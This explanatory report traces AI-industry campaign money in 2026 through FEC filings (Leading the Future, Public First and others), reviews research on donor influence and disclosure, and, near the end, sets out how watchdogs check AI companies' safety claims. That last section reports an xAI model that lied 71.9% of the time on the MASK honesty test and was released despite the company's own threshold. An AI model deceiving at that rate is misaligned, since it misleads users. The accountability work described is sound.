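To trace a donation to a super PAC, an outside group reads the reports that political committees file, identifies the donors, follows the money from one committee to the next, and finds which candidates it was spent to support or oppose. Leading the Future, a super PAC with backers in the AI industry, is a good example because its money passes through several committees and news outlets have published very different totals for it.

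### From the donor to the committee

The group first needs the committee's FEC number. It can search the FEC's website by name or look through the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026), which lists super PACs and what each raised and spent in 2025. The number identifies a committee more reliably than its name, because committees often have vague or similar names. Leading the Future's number is C00916114.

Super PACs report their finances on Form 3X, which has one schedule for money received and another for money paid out. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) for January to March lists only one donation, $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, on 11 February. This company is part of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Two further entries attribute half of the gift to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Adding all three entries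 would give $50 million, but the form's total is $25 million because the two further entries only show whose gift it was.

The group then has to connect donors with AI companies. Committees must ask individual donors for their employer, so a search for "OpenAI" finds the company's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. It misses his wife, Anna, who gave the same amount that day, because the committee's year-end report to the FEC lists no employer for her, only a note that the committee had asked for one. A search for the surname would find her. A search for the AI company Perplexity could also miss its $100,000 gift, which is listed under "Perplex AI Inc."

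Surnames can produce false matches too, so the group should look for a second link, such as a shared address or a news report. For example, NOTUS (2026), a political news site, confirms that the Brockmans are married.

The table combines Leading the Future's two reports up to 31 March 2026, in millions of dollars.

| | August to December 2025 | January to March 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, attributed equally to its two founders | 25.00 | 25.00 | 50.00 |
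| Greg and Anna Brockman | 25.00 | 0 | 25.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Bank interest | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| **Total raised** | **50.31** | **25.23** | **75.54** |
| Gifts to two affiliated super PACs | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| Other disbursements | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Running costs | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Independent expenditures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total spent** | **11.04** | **13.35** | **24.39** |
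| Cash at the end | 39.27 | 51.14 | |

These figures agree with *Leading the Future* (2026), a page in Transformer's AI Campaign Finance Tracker that credits Andreessen and Horowitz with $25 million each. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) also describes the February gift as the founders' own. But their firm's company made the payment, so it makes more sense to count it as investors' money than as a personal gift.

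### From the committee to the advertisements

Leading the Future took part in the elections by funding affiliates, and reported no independent expenditures of its own. On 15 December 2025 it gave $5 million each to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It gave each group another $5 million on 24 February 2026.

The group therefore has to look up the affiliates' independent expenditures. Each report names a candidate and shows how much the committee spent and whether it supported or opposed that person. These reports arrive much faster than Form 3X. A committee generally has 48 hours to report spending of $10,000 or more on a race, and 24 hours to report spending of $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election.

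By late November 2026, the four super PACs in the network had made 239 independent expenditures totalling $37.3 million in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Think Big spent the largest sum, $8.2 million, against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress. This completes the trail from Andreessen Horowitz through Leading the Future and Think Big to advertisements against Bores.

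Andreessen Horowitz supplied two-thirds of the donations to Leading the Future, so it is reasonable to call the firm its main funder. Anything more specific would need evidence from inside the network. The public records do not show that the firm chose Bores as a target. They also do not show that its money paid for a particular advertisement, because Leading the Future mixes its donors' money in one account.

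A trace can also understate spending if it misses a committee. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that American Mission spent more than $2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. That figure is correct for American Mission alone, but Citation Needed puts the whole network's support for her at $5.2 million. Nearly half of that total came from Building the Future, a super PAC that began running advertisements only in mid-October.

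### State filings and lobbying reports

On 4 March 2026, Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee in Tallahassee. The payment appears under "other disbursements", separately from the gifts to federal super PACs, and Transformer's list of transfers omits it. To find out how the committee spent the money, a researcher has to search Florida's records. Each of the 50 states has its own system, with different forms and deadlines, so compiling a national total takes far more work than compiling a federal one.

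Lobbying reports show what a donor's company wanted from Congress. According to Mondaq's *Navigating 2026 Compliance*, organisations report their lobbying quarterly on form LD-2, and they and their individual lobbyists report political contributions twice a year on form LD-203. An LD-203 could reveal, for example, that an AI company's lobbyist donated to a senator on the committee handling an AI bill.

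A company might lobby on a bill to override state AI laws in the same quarter that its president gives to a super PAC with the same aim. A group tracing the money should check several quarters of lobbying reports before drawing conclusions from the timing, because the company might have lobbied on that bill every quarter for two years. It also shouldn't add lobbying costs to donations, because a lobbyist's salary is not a campaign contribution.

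### How the same dollar gets counted twice

When Leading the Future gives Think Big $5 million, both committees correctly report it, the first as a payment and the second as a receipt. Adding up everything the committees received therefore counts the $5 million twice, once when the original donor gives it and again when it reaches Think Big.

Leading the Future and its affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, took in about $51 million in 2025. Their individual receipts of $50.3 million, $5.5 million and $5.25 million add up to about $61 million, but that total counts $10 million twice because Leading the Future transferred it to the two affiliates.

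Citation Needed seems to have made a smaller version of this mistake. It puts the network's "combined raised" figure at $80.8 million, but the donors it lists gave $75.85 million. The difference almost exactly matches a $5 million transfer to Think Big, which the tracker appears to have counted as a new donation.

Spending figures can also count the same money twice. According to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), which relays FEC data, Leading the Future had given $47 million to other committees by 14 October 2026. If a reporter added this to the $37.3 million the network spent on independent expenditures, the total would be $84.3 million, more than the network had raised. To avoid this, anyone tracking the money should count donations only when they enter the network and advertising only when the network pays for it.

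### The claim of $125 million

In January 2026, Leading the Future said its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported only $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million left, based on FEC filings.

Bloomberg Law's figure is easy to reproduce. Leading the Future received $50.1 million in donations, investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and Lonsdale Enterprises, a company of investor Joe Lonsdale, gave American Mission $250,000. These donations total $50.85 million, excluding transfers and interest.

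NOTUS reports that the network's $125 million claim also covers nonprofit advocacy groups, which do not report their donations to the FEC. Part of the extra $74 million could have gone to nonprofits such as Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) organisation. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* later reported the $125 million as Leading the Future's own total without mentioning the nonprofits, which makes the super PAC sound much richer than its filings show.

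But nonprofits are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The network claimed only about $20 million more in cash than its super PACs reported. If the nonprofits had received $74 million, they would have had to spend about $54 million of it by the end of December, about four months after Leading the Future launched.

Pledges may explain much of the rest. Andreessen Horowitz paid its second $25 million in February 2026, after the period the claim covers. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the New York Times, reports that Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September. If the network counted both sums in advance, the nonprofits would have raised about $24 million, which is much closer to the extra cash. No public record confirms this, so outsiders can check only $50.85 million of the claim.

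The filings also cast doubt on NOTUS's report that Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025. The super PAC spent $11.04 million that year, and all but $500,000 of it went to the two affiliates and running costs. If Build American AI received $5 million, most of it must have come from somewhere else.

### What each network raised and spent

The Leading the Future network has received $75.85 million in known donations, including $50.75 million from investors and $25 million of the Brockmans' personal money. The only known donation from an AI company is Perplexity's $100,000. OpenAI itself is not among the known donors, though Citation Needed's list of "related companies" shows it with $25 million, which is the sum of the Brockmans' gifts.

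The main committee raised only about $440,000 between the end of March and 14 October, most of which could be bank interest. That brought its total to $75.98 million, of which $23.8 million was left. Half of the network's $37.3 million in election spending supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed Democrats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network's largest general-election spending was on Graham, who lost.

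The rival network, Public First, supports stricter AI rules. It consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs: Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic races, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republican ones. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June 2026, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million, a figure that may include Amodei's gift.

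Anthropic had already given Public First Action $20 million, and in July it announced another $20 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records, the company stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. The $40 million should therefore not be added to the network's campaign spending. But the gift could still free up other money for elections. If Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million of its own money on policy research, and Anthropic's gift covers that research instead, the nonprofit can spend its $10 million on campaigns.

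Public First's total spending is harder to establish than Leading the Future's, but its minimum spending on the primaries can be estimated from other figures. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future's side had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his analysis. That leaves at most $29.9 million of its $37.3 million for the primaries, so Public First's side must have spent at least $20.8 million. The estimate is rough because trackers can classify the same advertisement differently.

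**Meta.** Meta has concentrated on state elections and uses company money. In 2025 it set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, and a separate committee for California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races that year. That figure is not comparable with the other networks' totals because it is a plan, which could change. To find out what Meta actually spent, a group would have to combine its committees' reports from each state where they were active.

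Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from tech workers, favours strong AI safety rules. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the group later spent more than $1 million against each of two congressional candidates.

AI executives also give to committees unrelated to AI. *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (Singh, 2026) reports that Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with President Trump, in the second half of 2025. He and his wife gave the same amount to Leading the Future. The MAGA Inc. donation belongs in an account of Brockman's political influence but not in a total for AI campaigns, since he may have supported Trump for reasons unrelated to AI.

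| Network | Company money | Executives, staff and families | Investors | Election spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $0.1 million | $25 million | $50.75 million | $37.3 million by late November |
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic, not for elections | More than $2 million by June | None identified | At least $20.8 million in the primaries |
| Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 | None identified | None identified | Mostly in state reports |
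| Guardrails Alliance | None identified | Amount unclear | None identified | More than $2 million |

The donation figures stop before election day. Post-election reports, which run to 23 November and were due by 3 December, could change the totals for every network. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), for example, shows that the committee paid out $170.7 million between 15 October and 23 November, more than a third of its spending for the year.

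### The trackers

Most people will never read a Form 3X, so they rely on trackers that summarise the filings. Transformer runs one for AI super PACs. Each committee's page lists its top donors, its gifts to other super PACs and its spending on each candidate. The donor entries link to the original filings, so readers can check a large donation in a few minutes.

Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit whose funders have included Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety research. This connection matters to readers because safety groups are one side of the political fight that the tracker covers, but the tracker's page on Leading the Future does not name a funder. The numbers match the filings, though, and show no obvious bias. Transformer labels Leading the Future "pro-innovation", a description the super PAC would probably accept.

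Spending figures shown side by side can cover different periods. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) lists $2.51 million in independent expenditures next to $0 in total spending, and both figures are accurate. Committees report independent expenditures within a day or two, so that figure runs to 1 December. The total comes from a regular report that ended on 30 September, before the advertising began.

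General-purpose trackers can also show out-of-date totals. ProPublica's *Leaders We Deserve*, a page about a committee unconnected with AI, lists $0 in independent expenditures alongside a notice of $150,000 in such spending. The $0 total covers only the period up to 31 January, and the committee filed the notice in July.

Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White's newsletter, runs a broader tracker that groups committees into networks and donors by company, which makes it the quickest way to see all of Leading the Future's affiliates together. The tracker lists the network's remaining cash as zero, probably because a figure is missing, since the main committee alone had $23.8 million in mid-October.

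Follow the Crypto, another of White's projects, groups gifts by a firm and its partners in the same way. Its entry for Andreessen Horowitz includes $250,000 that partner Alex Rampell gave to a pro-Israel super PAC. Grouping the gifts helps readers see how politically active the firm's leaders are, but it would be a mistake to count Rampell's gift as AI lobbying by the firm.

A site bearing the name Guardrails Alliance maps how money flows from Leading the Future's donors to its affiliates. If the super PAC of that name runs the site, the map is the work of a political opponent of Leading the Future. Its method is sound and clearly stated. It takes donations and transfers from the FEC and independent expenditures from Transformer. Because it reuses Transformer's spending figures, it can't independently confirm them. The map also uses filings from only three committees, omitting Building the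 Future and American Mission Florida.

A group publishing its own total could use these trackers to find the committees, then take the numbers from the filings. It should date every figure and keep gifts between affiliates in a separate column so that other researchers can find any mistakes quickly.

### What filings miss

Andreessen Horowitz made its first gift to Leading the Future on 22 August 2025, but it did not appear in a public filing until 30 January 2026, more than five months later. Reports are more frequent in an election year, and the firm's second gift took nine weeks to appear.

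Building the Future spent $2.51 million on a Senate race within a few weeks of the vote, while its latest regular report listed no donors. Voters could quickly find out that the committee supported Graham, but they could only infer who funded it from its affiliation. Candidates have to report large last-minute donations within 48 hours. Congress could apply the same rule to super PACs, which already report their independent expenditures that fast.

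The FEC's problems can add to the delay. UA.News reports that an attempted hack eight days before the November election disabled its electronic filing system for two days. The agency's staff has fallen from 356 to 255 since 2010, while the money it has to track has grown from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion. The FEC also has too few commissioners to approve a fine, so a committee that files late or leaves out a donor's employer currently faces little risk of a penalty.

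**Pledges.** A promised donation does not appear in an FEC report until the money arrives. Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in backing, according to press reports, but it had still not received that much in donations by mid-October 2026. Public pledges can still affect politics, because a legislator may avoid an AI bill if she expects a $10 million campaign against her. Researchers studying this pressure should record pledges separately from donations, noting the date of each claim and who made it.

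A committee has to report which company it paid for an advertisement, but that company may pass the money on to others. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. If so, the public can see which candidates the network supported but not which firms made or placed most of the advertisements. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint about the network concerns this practice.

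**State committees.** Federal records show that $3 million went to Florida, but not which state politicians benefited. This gap matters especially for AI because state legislatures have passed most American AI safety laws. State races may also cost a company less to influence than congressional ones, and fewer reporters are likely to cover them.

NOTUS explains that a nonprofit with private donors, such as Build American AI or Public First Action, can run advertisements about how well a candidate has handled AI without reporting them as campaign spending, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". The nonprofit does have to report broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election if they cost more than a set amount, but it usually has to name only the donors who gave to fund them.

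Nonprofit money also reached the Bores race. The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $21.3 million on it, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against Bores, so Public First's must have spent about $13 million supporting him. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which did much of that supporting spending, received $3.3 million from Public First PAC and nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action between April and June.

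The $3.3 million came from a super PAC that names its donors. The $10 million came from a nonprofit that doesn't, and if Public First Action respected Anthropic's restriction, none of it was Anthropic's money. In this race, the side that wants more transparency from AI companies was therefore less transparent about its own donors. The public can look up who paid for the campaign against Bores, but not who paid for most of the campaign for him.

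## Whether donations buy influence and whether naming donors matters

Knowing who gave $25 million to a super PAC is of little use unless the money has some effect or people care who gave it. Experiments give fairly good evidence that donors get better access to legislators, but nobody has measured how much the AI industry's money has changed policy. Naming donors can change what people think of an advertisement, and in 2026 publicity probably helped change one very large donor's plans.

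### Donors get better meetings

Companies tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, and legislators like to meet people who agree with them, so donors might get more meetings even if money had no effect. Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided this problem by using a randomised experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices, all of one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend. Kalla and Broockman grouped similar offices, mostly in threes, and randomly chose one from each group. CREDO described the visitors as "local campaign donors" in its emails to the chosen offices and as "local constituents" in its emails to the rest. It did not claim in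 any email that the visitors had donated to the legislator whose office it was contacting.

Of the offices that heard about the donations, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others. For meetings with any senior official, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Gaps that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting at all (48.4% against 43.3%), so the main benefit was meeting someone more powerful.

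The 12.5% represents only eight offices, and the 2.4% only three. The experiment also can't show why the offices behaved this way. They may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors know more about policy. It also doesn't show that better meetings change laws. The same share of legislators in each group went on to cosponsor the bill, but only nine did so in total, which is too few to conclude much.

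Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no evidence that donors do better when they request public records from American cities. The two results are compatible because a city generally has a legal duty to answer a records request, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

Kalla and Broockman expect wealthy donors to gain at least as much as CREDO's members did, which is plausible for someone who can give $25 million. In 2026, though, some Democrats had reason to avoid AI donors in public. A private meeting would have been less risky for them than a donation that appears in a filing.

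### Nonprofits that repeat their donors' arguments

A company can also pay for influence by giving to charities. Federal agencies invite public comments before they issue a rule, and they may give extra weight to comments from a nonprofit that appears to have no stake in it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) linked grants from corporate foundations to comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2016.

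A nonprofit that had recently received a grant was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the donor company, according to Chicago Booth's summary. The analysis covered grants of at least $5,000 and comments within the following year. The 76% is a relative increase, so if 1 in 100 nonprofits would have commented anyway, the grant would raise that to fewer than 2 in 100.

The nonprofits' comments also resembled those of the companies that funded them. When a company's recent grantees commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's own comments.

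Companies may fund groups that already share their interests. The researchers tried to control for this, but they could not randomly assign the grants, so some of the pattern may still reflect shared views. An agency's discussion can also echo a company's language without the agency changing the rule in the company's favour. The results are still worrying because a regulator who doesn't know about a grant may mistake one company's opinion for two independent ones.

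A companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times what companies' political committees give each year.

Neither study is about AI companies, but an AI company's grant to a research institute could have the same effect, as could a safety-minded foundation's grant to an advocacy group. Agencies could reduce the problem by asking everyone who comments on a rule to name any large funder with a stake in it.

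### Four races with AI money

Election spending is much easier to see than these grants. The table shows four 2026 races in which AI-related groups spent heavily.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores; roughly $13 million to $19 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39% |
| North Carolina's 4th district, Democratic primary | More than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam |
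| South Carolina, US Senate | At least $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| California's 34th district, general election | More than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez; $300,000 for Angela Gonzales-Torres | Gomez lost to Gonzales-Torres |

Leading the Future could claim Bores's defeat in New York as a victory, since he had co-written the state's RAISE Act. But Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the winner, Lasher, was already the favourite. The retiring congressman had chosen him as his successor, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher afterwards promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told both AI camps that he would not take cues from them.

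Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Someone who voted against him because of immigration was not rejecting his AI law. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of Leading the Future's donors, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

Estimates of spending for Bores vary, probably because they include different committees. By every estimate, his AI-related supporters outspent Leading the Future, but he still lost. He might have lost by more without their money, or he might never have become well known without Leading the Future's attacks.

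Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. The $1.6 million supporting her came from a Public First super PAC, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). In a close race, that money could have made the difference, but so could her advantages as an incumbent.

Stan reports that Andrews made AI an issue in South Carolina by calling her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham received only 46.5% of the vote in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. The slogan may have helped Andrews, but Democrats also won unexpected victories in states such as Texas, so a national swing probably explains much of the result.

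Guardrails Alliance spent money against Gomez in California, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Sitting members of Congress rarely lose, but Gomez had won only narrowly in 2022, so he was vulnerable before the group existed.

### Why a high win rate is weak evidence

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed have won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. The higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that Leading the Future spent its money better.

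A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance should expect 42 winners even if its advertisements persuade nobody. Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats, and Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

A seat that is safe for one party can still have a close primary, so money spent there isn't necessarily wasted. Donors also sometimes rush to help a candidate in trouble, which can make spending look harmful. The spending on Graham may be an example.

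To measure the effect of an advertisement, researchers need similar voters who did not see it. In 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let Gerber and colleagues randomly assign where and when some of its television advertisements ran. The advertisements clearly raised his support, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on the AI advertisements of 2026.

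### Influence without winning

A super PAC may not need to win many races if it can frighten legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help. Newsday (2026) reports that Bores warned the attacks would deter other lawmakers.

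This kind of influence is hard to detect because a bill that a legislator is too afraid to write leaves no record. Kalla and Broockman say that studying only the money donors have spent is like judging the role of guns in robberies only by the shots fired.

The threat appears to have limits. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending.

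However, Leading the Future can get much of what it wants if Congress does nothing. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a few cautious senators can be enough to stop one. Researchers could look for deterrence by checking whether state legislators, especially those planning to run for Congress, sponsored fewer AI safety bills after the attacks on Bores began. They would also have to separate the effect of the attacks from that of changes in public opinion.

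### Whether voters care who paid

Voters can react to a donor only if they learn the donor's name, and ads in federal elections usually don't include it. A viewer in Manhattan might have seen that Think Big paid for an ad attacking Bores without learning that most of the money behind Think Big came from Andreessen Horowitz.

Two experiments suggest that disclosing an outside group's donors can weaken its attacks on candidates. In Dowling and Wichowsky's *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), participants saw a group's attack on a candidate, and those who also learned about the group's donors generally thought better of the candidate than those who did not. Ridout, Franz and Fowler's *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) compared an attack by a candidate with the same attack by an unfamiliar group. The group's version was more effective, but its advantage disappeared when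 participants learned about its donors.

Dowling and Wichowsky later found that many viewers don't connect a group's attack with the candidate it helps, so that candidate can benefit without taking the blame. Lasher, for example, could criticise both AI networks after one had spent $8.2 million against his rival.

These experiments showed participants the donor information and measured their reactions soon afterwards. Real voters may never see it, may forget it by election day, or may already know enough without it. In a 2013 experiment on a ballot question, David Primo found that news based on disclosure records added almost nothing to people's knowledge of where interest groups stood.

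Disclosure probably matters most when a group is unfamiliar and its name is uninformative, as is true of most AI super PACs. California requires many political advertisements to list their largest donors on screen. A federal version of that rule would help voters more than filings few of them will read, though it should also cover the nonprofits that pass money to super PACs.

Polls from 2026 strongly suggest that AI is unpopular. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision.

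That second figure may exaggerate how much the issue mattered, because people often call an issue important when a pollster names it. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, although its importance had grown faster than any other issue's. None of these questions was about money from AI companies. A voter who dislikes data centres may not care who paid for an advertisement, especially one about immigration.

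### Greg Brockman changes his mind

The super PAC Leading the Future had said that Greg Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million. They gave $25 million in 2025, but the rest, which the super PAC expected by the end of March 2026, never came. In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

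The dates don't fit NDTV Profit's account, which links the decision to staff anger after the Bores race. OpenAI published a statement about the super PAC on 2 June and Brockman wrote his message on 12 June, but Bores did not lose the primary until 23 June. The campaign against Bores could still have influenced Brockman. The public learned of the message only at the end of September.

Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits staff pressure for Brockman's decision to back down. Guardrails Alliance and Representative Greg Casar also claimed that pressure had worked, though both had campaigned against Leading the Future and had an interest in saying so. Brockman's own message is better evidence, but he had already missed the March deadline and had said in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending, so he may have had other reasons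 too.

Campaign-finance law is only partly why Brockman's support for Leading the Future is publicly known. The group advertised his support when it launched, months before any filing named him. The filings added the exact amount and made the gift harder to play down.

OpenAI changed what it said about the super PAC, declaring in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that no outside political group spoke for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes two researchers who welcomed the statement, but criticises it for leaving out the role of Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, in setting up the super PAC.

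Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Andreessen Horowitz faced similar publicity and paid its second $25 million anyway. A venture capital firm may be harder to shame than an executive whose researchers object, particularly when they could easily find jobs elsewhere.

### Boycotts

Customers can also put pressure on donors. After news that the Brockmans had given $25 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports the campaign but gives no cancellation figures. The boycott may have added to Brockman's doubts about further donations, but in his message to staff he mentioned the effect on colleagues, not lost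 customers.

In 2010 the retailer Target gave $150,000 to a group that supported a candidate for governor of Minnesota who opposed same-sex marriage. Customers organised a boycott, and Target's chief executive apologised to employees. The company later created a committee of executives to review its political donations but did not stop making them.

### Sincere donors and frightened ones

People who donate to change AI policy may believe in the policies they support. Brockman says he supports politicians who defend AI even though it is unpopular, and that the technology's benefits matter more than any one company. His largest earlier political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. A critic could say he started giving more when OpenAI had more to gain from government, and he could reply that AI had become more important. Dario Amodei's motives for giving $1 million to a group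 that favours regulation are also hard to judge, because he could sincerely fear AI and also run a company that might benefit from the rules he supports.

The public has an interest in a political donation even when the donor is sincere. The donors in Kalla and Broockman's study presumably cared about the chemical bill, but those whose donations the offices knew about got better meetings than the others.

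The stronger objection is that disclosure can punish people for lawful opinions. Brendan Eich became chief executive of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in March 2014. He had given $1,000 in 2008 to a campaign against same-sex marriage in California, and public records listed the donation under his name. The dating site OkCupid asked its users to stop using Firefox, and Eich resigned within two weeks of becoming chief executive. Someone who approves of the Target boycott might still find this troubling, since Eich had given a modest sum of his own money six years earlier.

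Small donors at AI companies could face the same problem. Inc. (2026) reports that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other candidates who had written AI laws. Transformer calculated this total from records that a manager could also use to look up which engineers gave. California forbids employers to punish staff for their politics, but an engineer might not want to rely on a lawsuit to enforce that protection.

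The evidence on how many donors disclosure deters is mixed. Wood and Spencer's *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (2016) compared states that made donations more visible with states that did not, and found that on average fewer than one donor per candidate stopped giving. But Raymond La Raja found in a 2014 study that some people became less willing to make small donations when they learned their names would be public, particularly if those around them held different views.

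Federal committees generally have to name anyone who gives them more than $200 in total over a year or an election cycle. Congress could raise that threshold to, say, $2,000 without hiding any of the gifts that dominate AI politics. The threshold should not go much higher, because that would make it harder to catch a company that illegally reimburses ten engineers for donations of $3,000 each.

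## How outside groups can check company claims, and the limits on them

Donation records do not cover most of what AI companies tell the public, such as promises to test their models, assurances that a launch followed the rules, and statements of support for regulation. Outside groups can check many of these claims without inside access by comparing them with filings, later versions of the same document, and the company's later actions. However, many of these groups have their own stake in AI policy, and companies can make the work expensive for them.

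### How to check a claim

A group checking a company's claim should first save the exact words and the date, because the company can edit a web page without telling anyone. It should also record who made the claim, because a chief executive's aside in an interview is weaker evidence of company policy than a document the company published. Groups can automate the saving, as Open Terms Archive does to track the terms of online services. Since November 2025 it has recorded 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day, and a group could do the same with safety frameworks.

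The group then decides whether the claim is a promise, a statement of fact or a policy position. "We will test every major model before release" is a promise, which the company can keep, break or withdraw. "We tested this model before release" is a statement of fact, which was either true or false when the company made it. "We support federal regulation" is a policy position. The company's lobbying may seem to conflict with that position, but a company that changes its mind about a bill has not lied.

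Before looking for evidence, an outside group should write down what would confirm the company's claim and what would refute it. This is easiest when the company has committed to a number. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes such a case from the work of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies on a site called Watchtower. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Anyone with a copy of the framework from that week can check whether it contains that exemption.

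Outside groups should give the company a chance to reply before they publish, and sometimes a second chance. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, and a spokesperson answered that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done additional safety evaluations.

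A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That is plausible but unproven. In its second reply, Google said it had done more testing, so the complaint shifted to why it had not published the results.

Finally, the group should correct its mistakes openly. Gallagher writes that a later xAI model had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. The threshold limits lying, so she presumably means that the model lied 49% of the time. Small slips like this give a company an excuse to dismiss the rest. Fortune handled corrections well in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), adding a note at the end that it had moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline and clarified a point about the company's safety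 report.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

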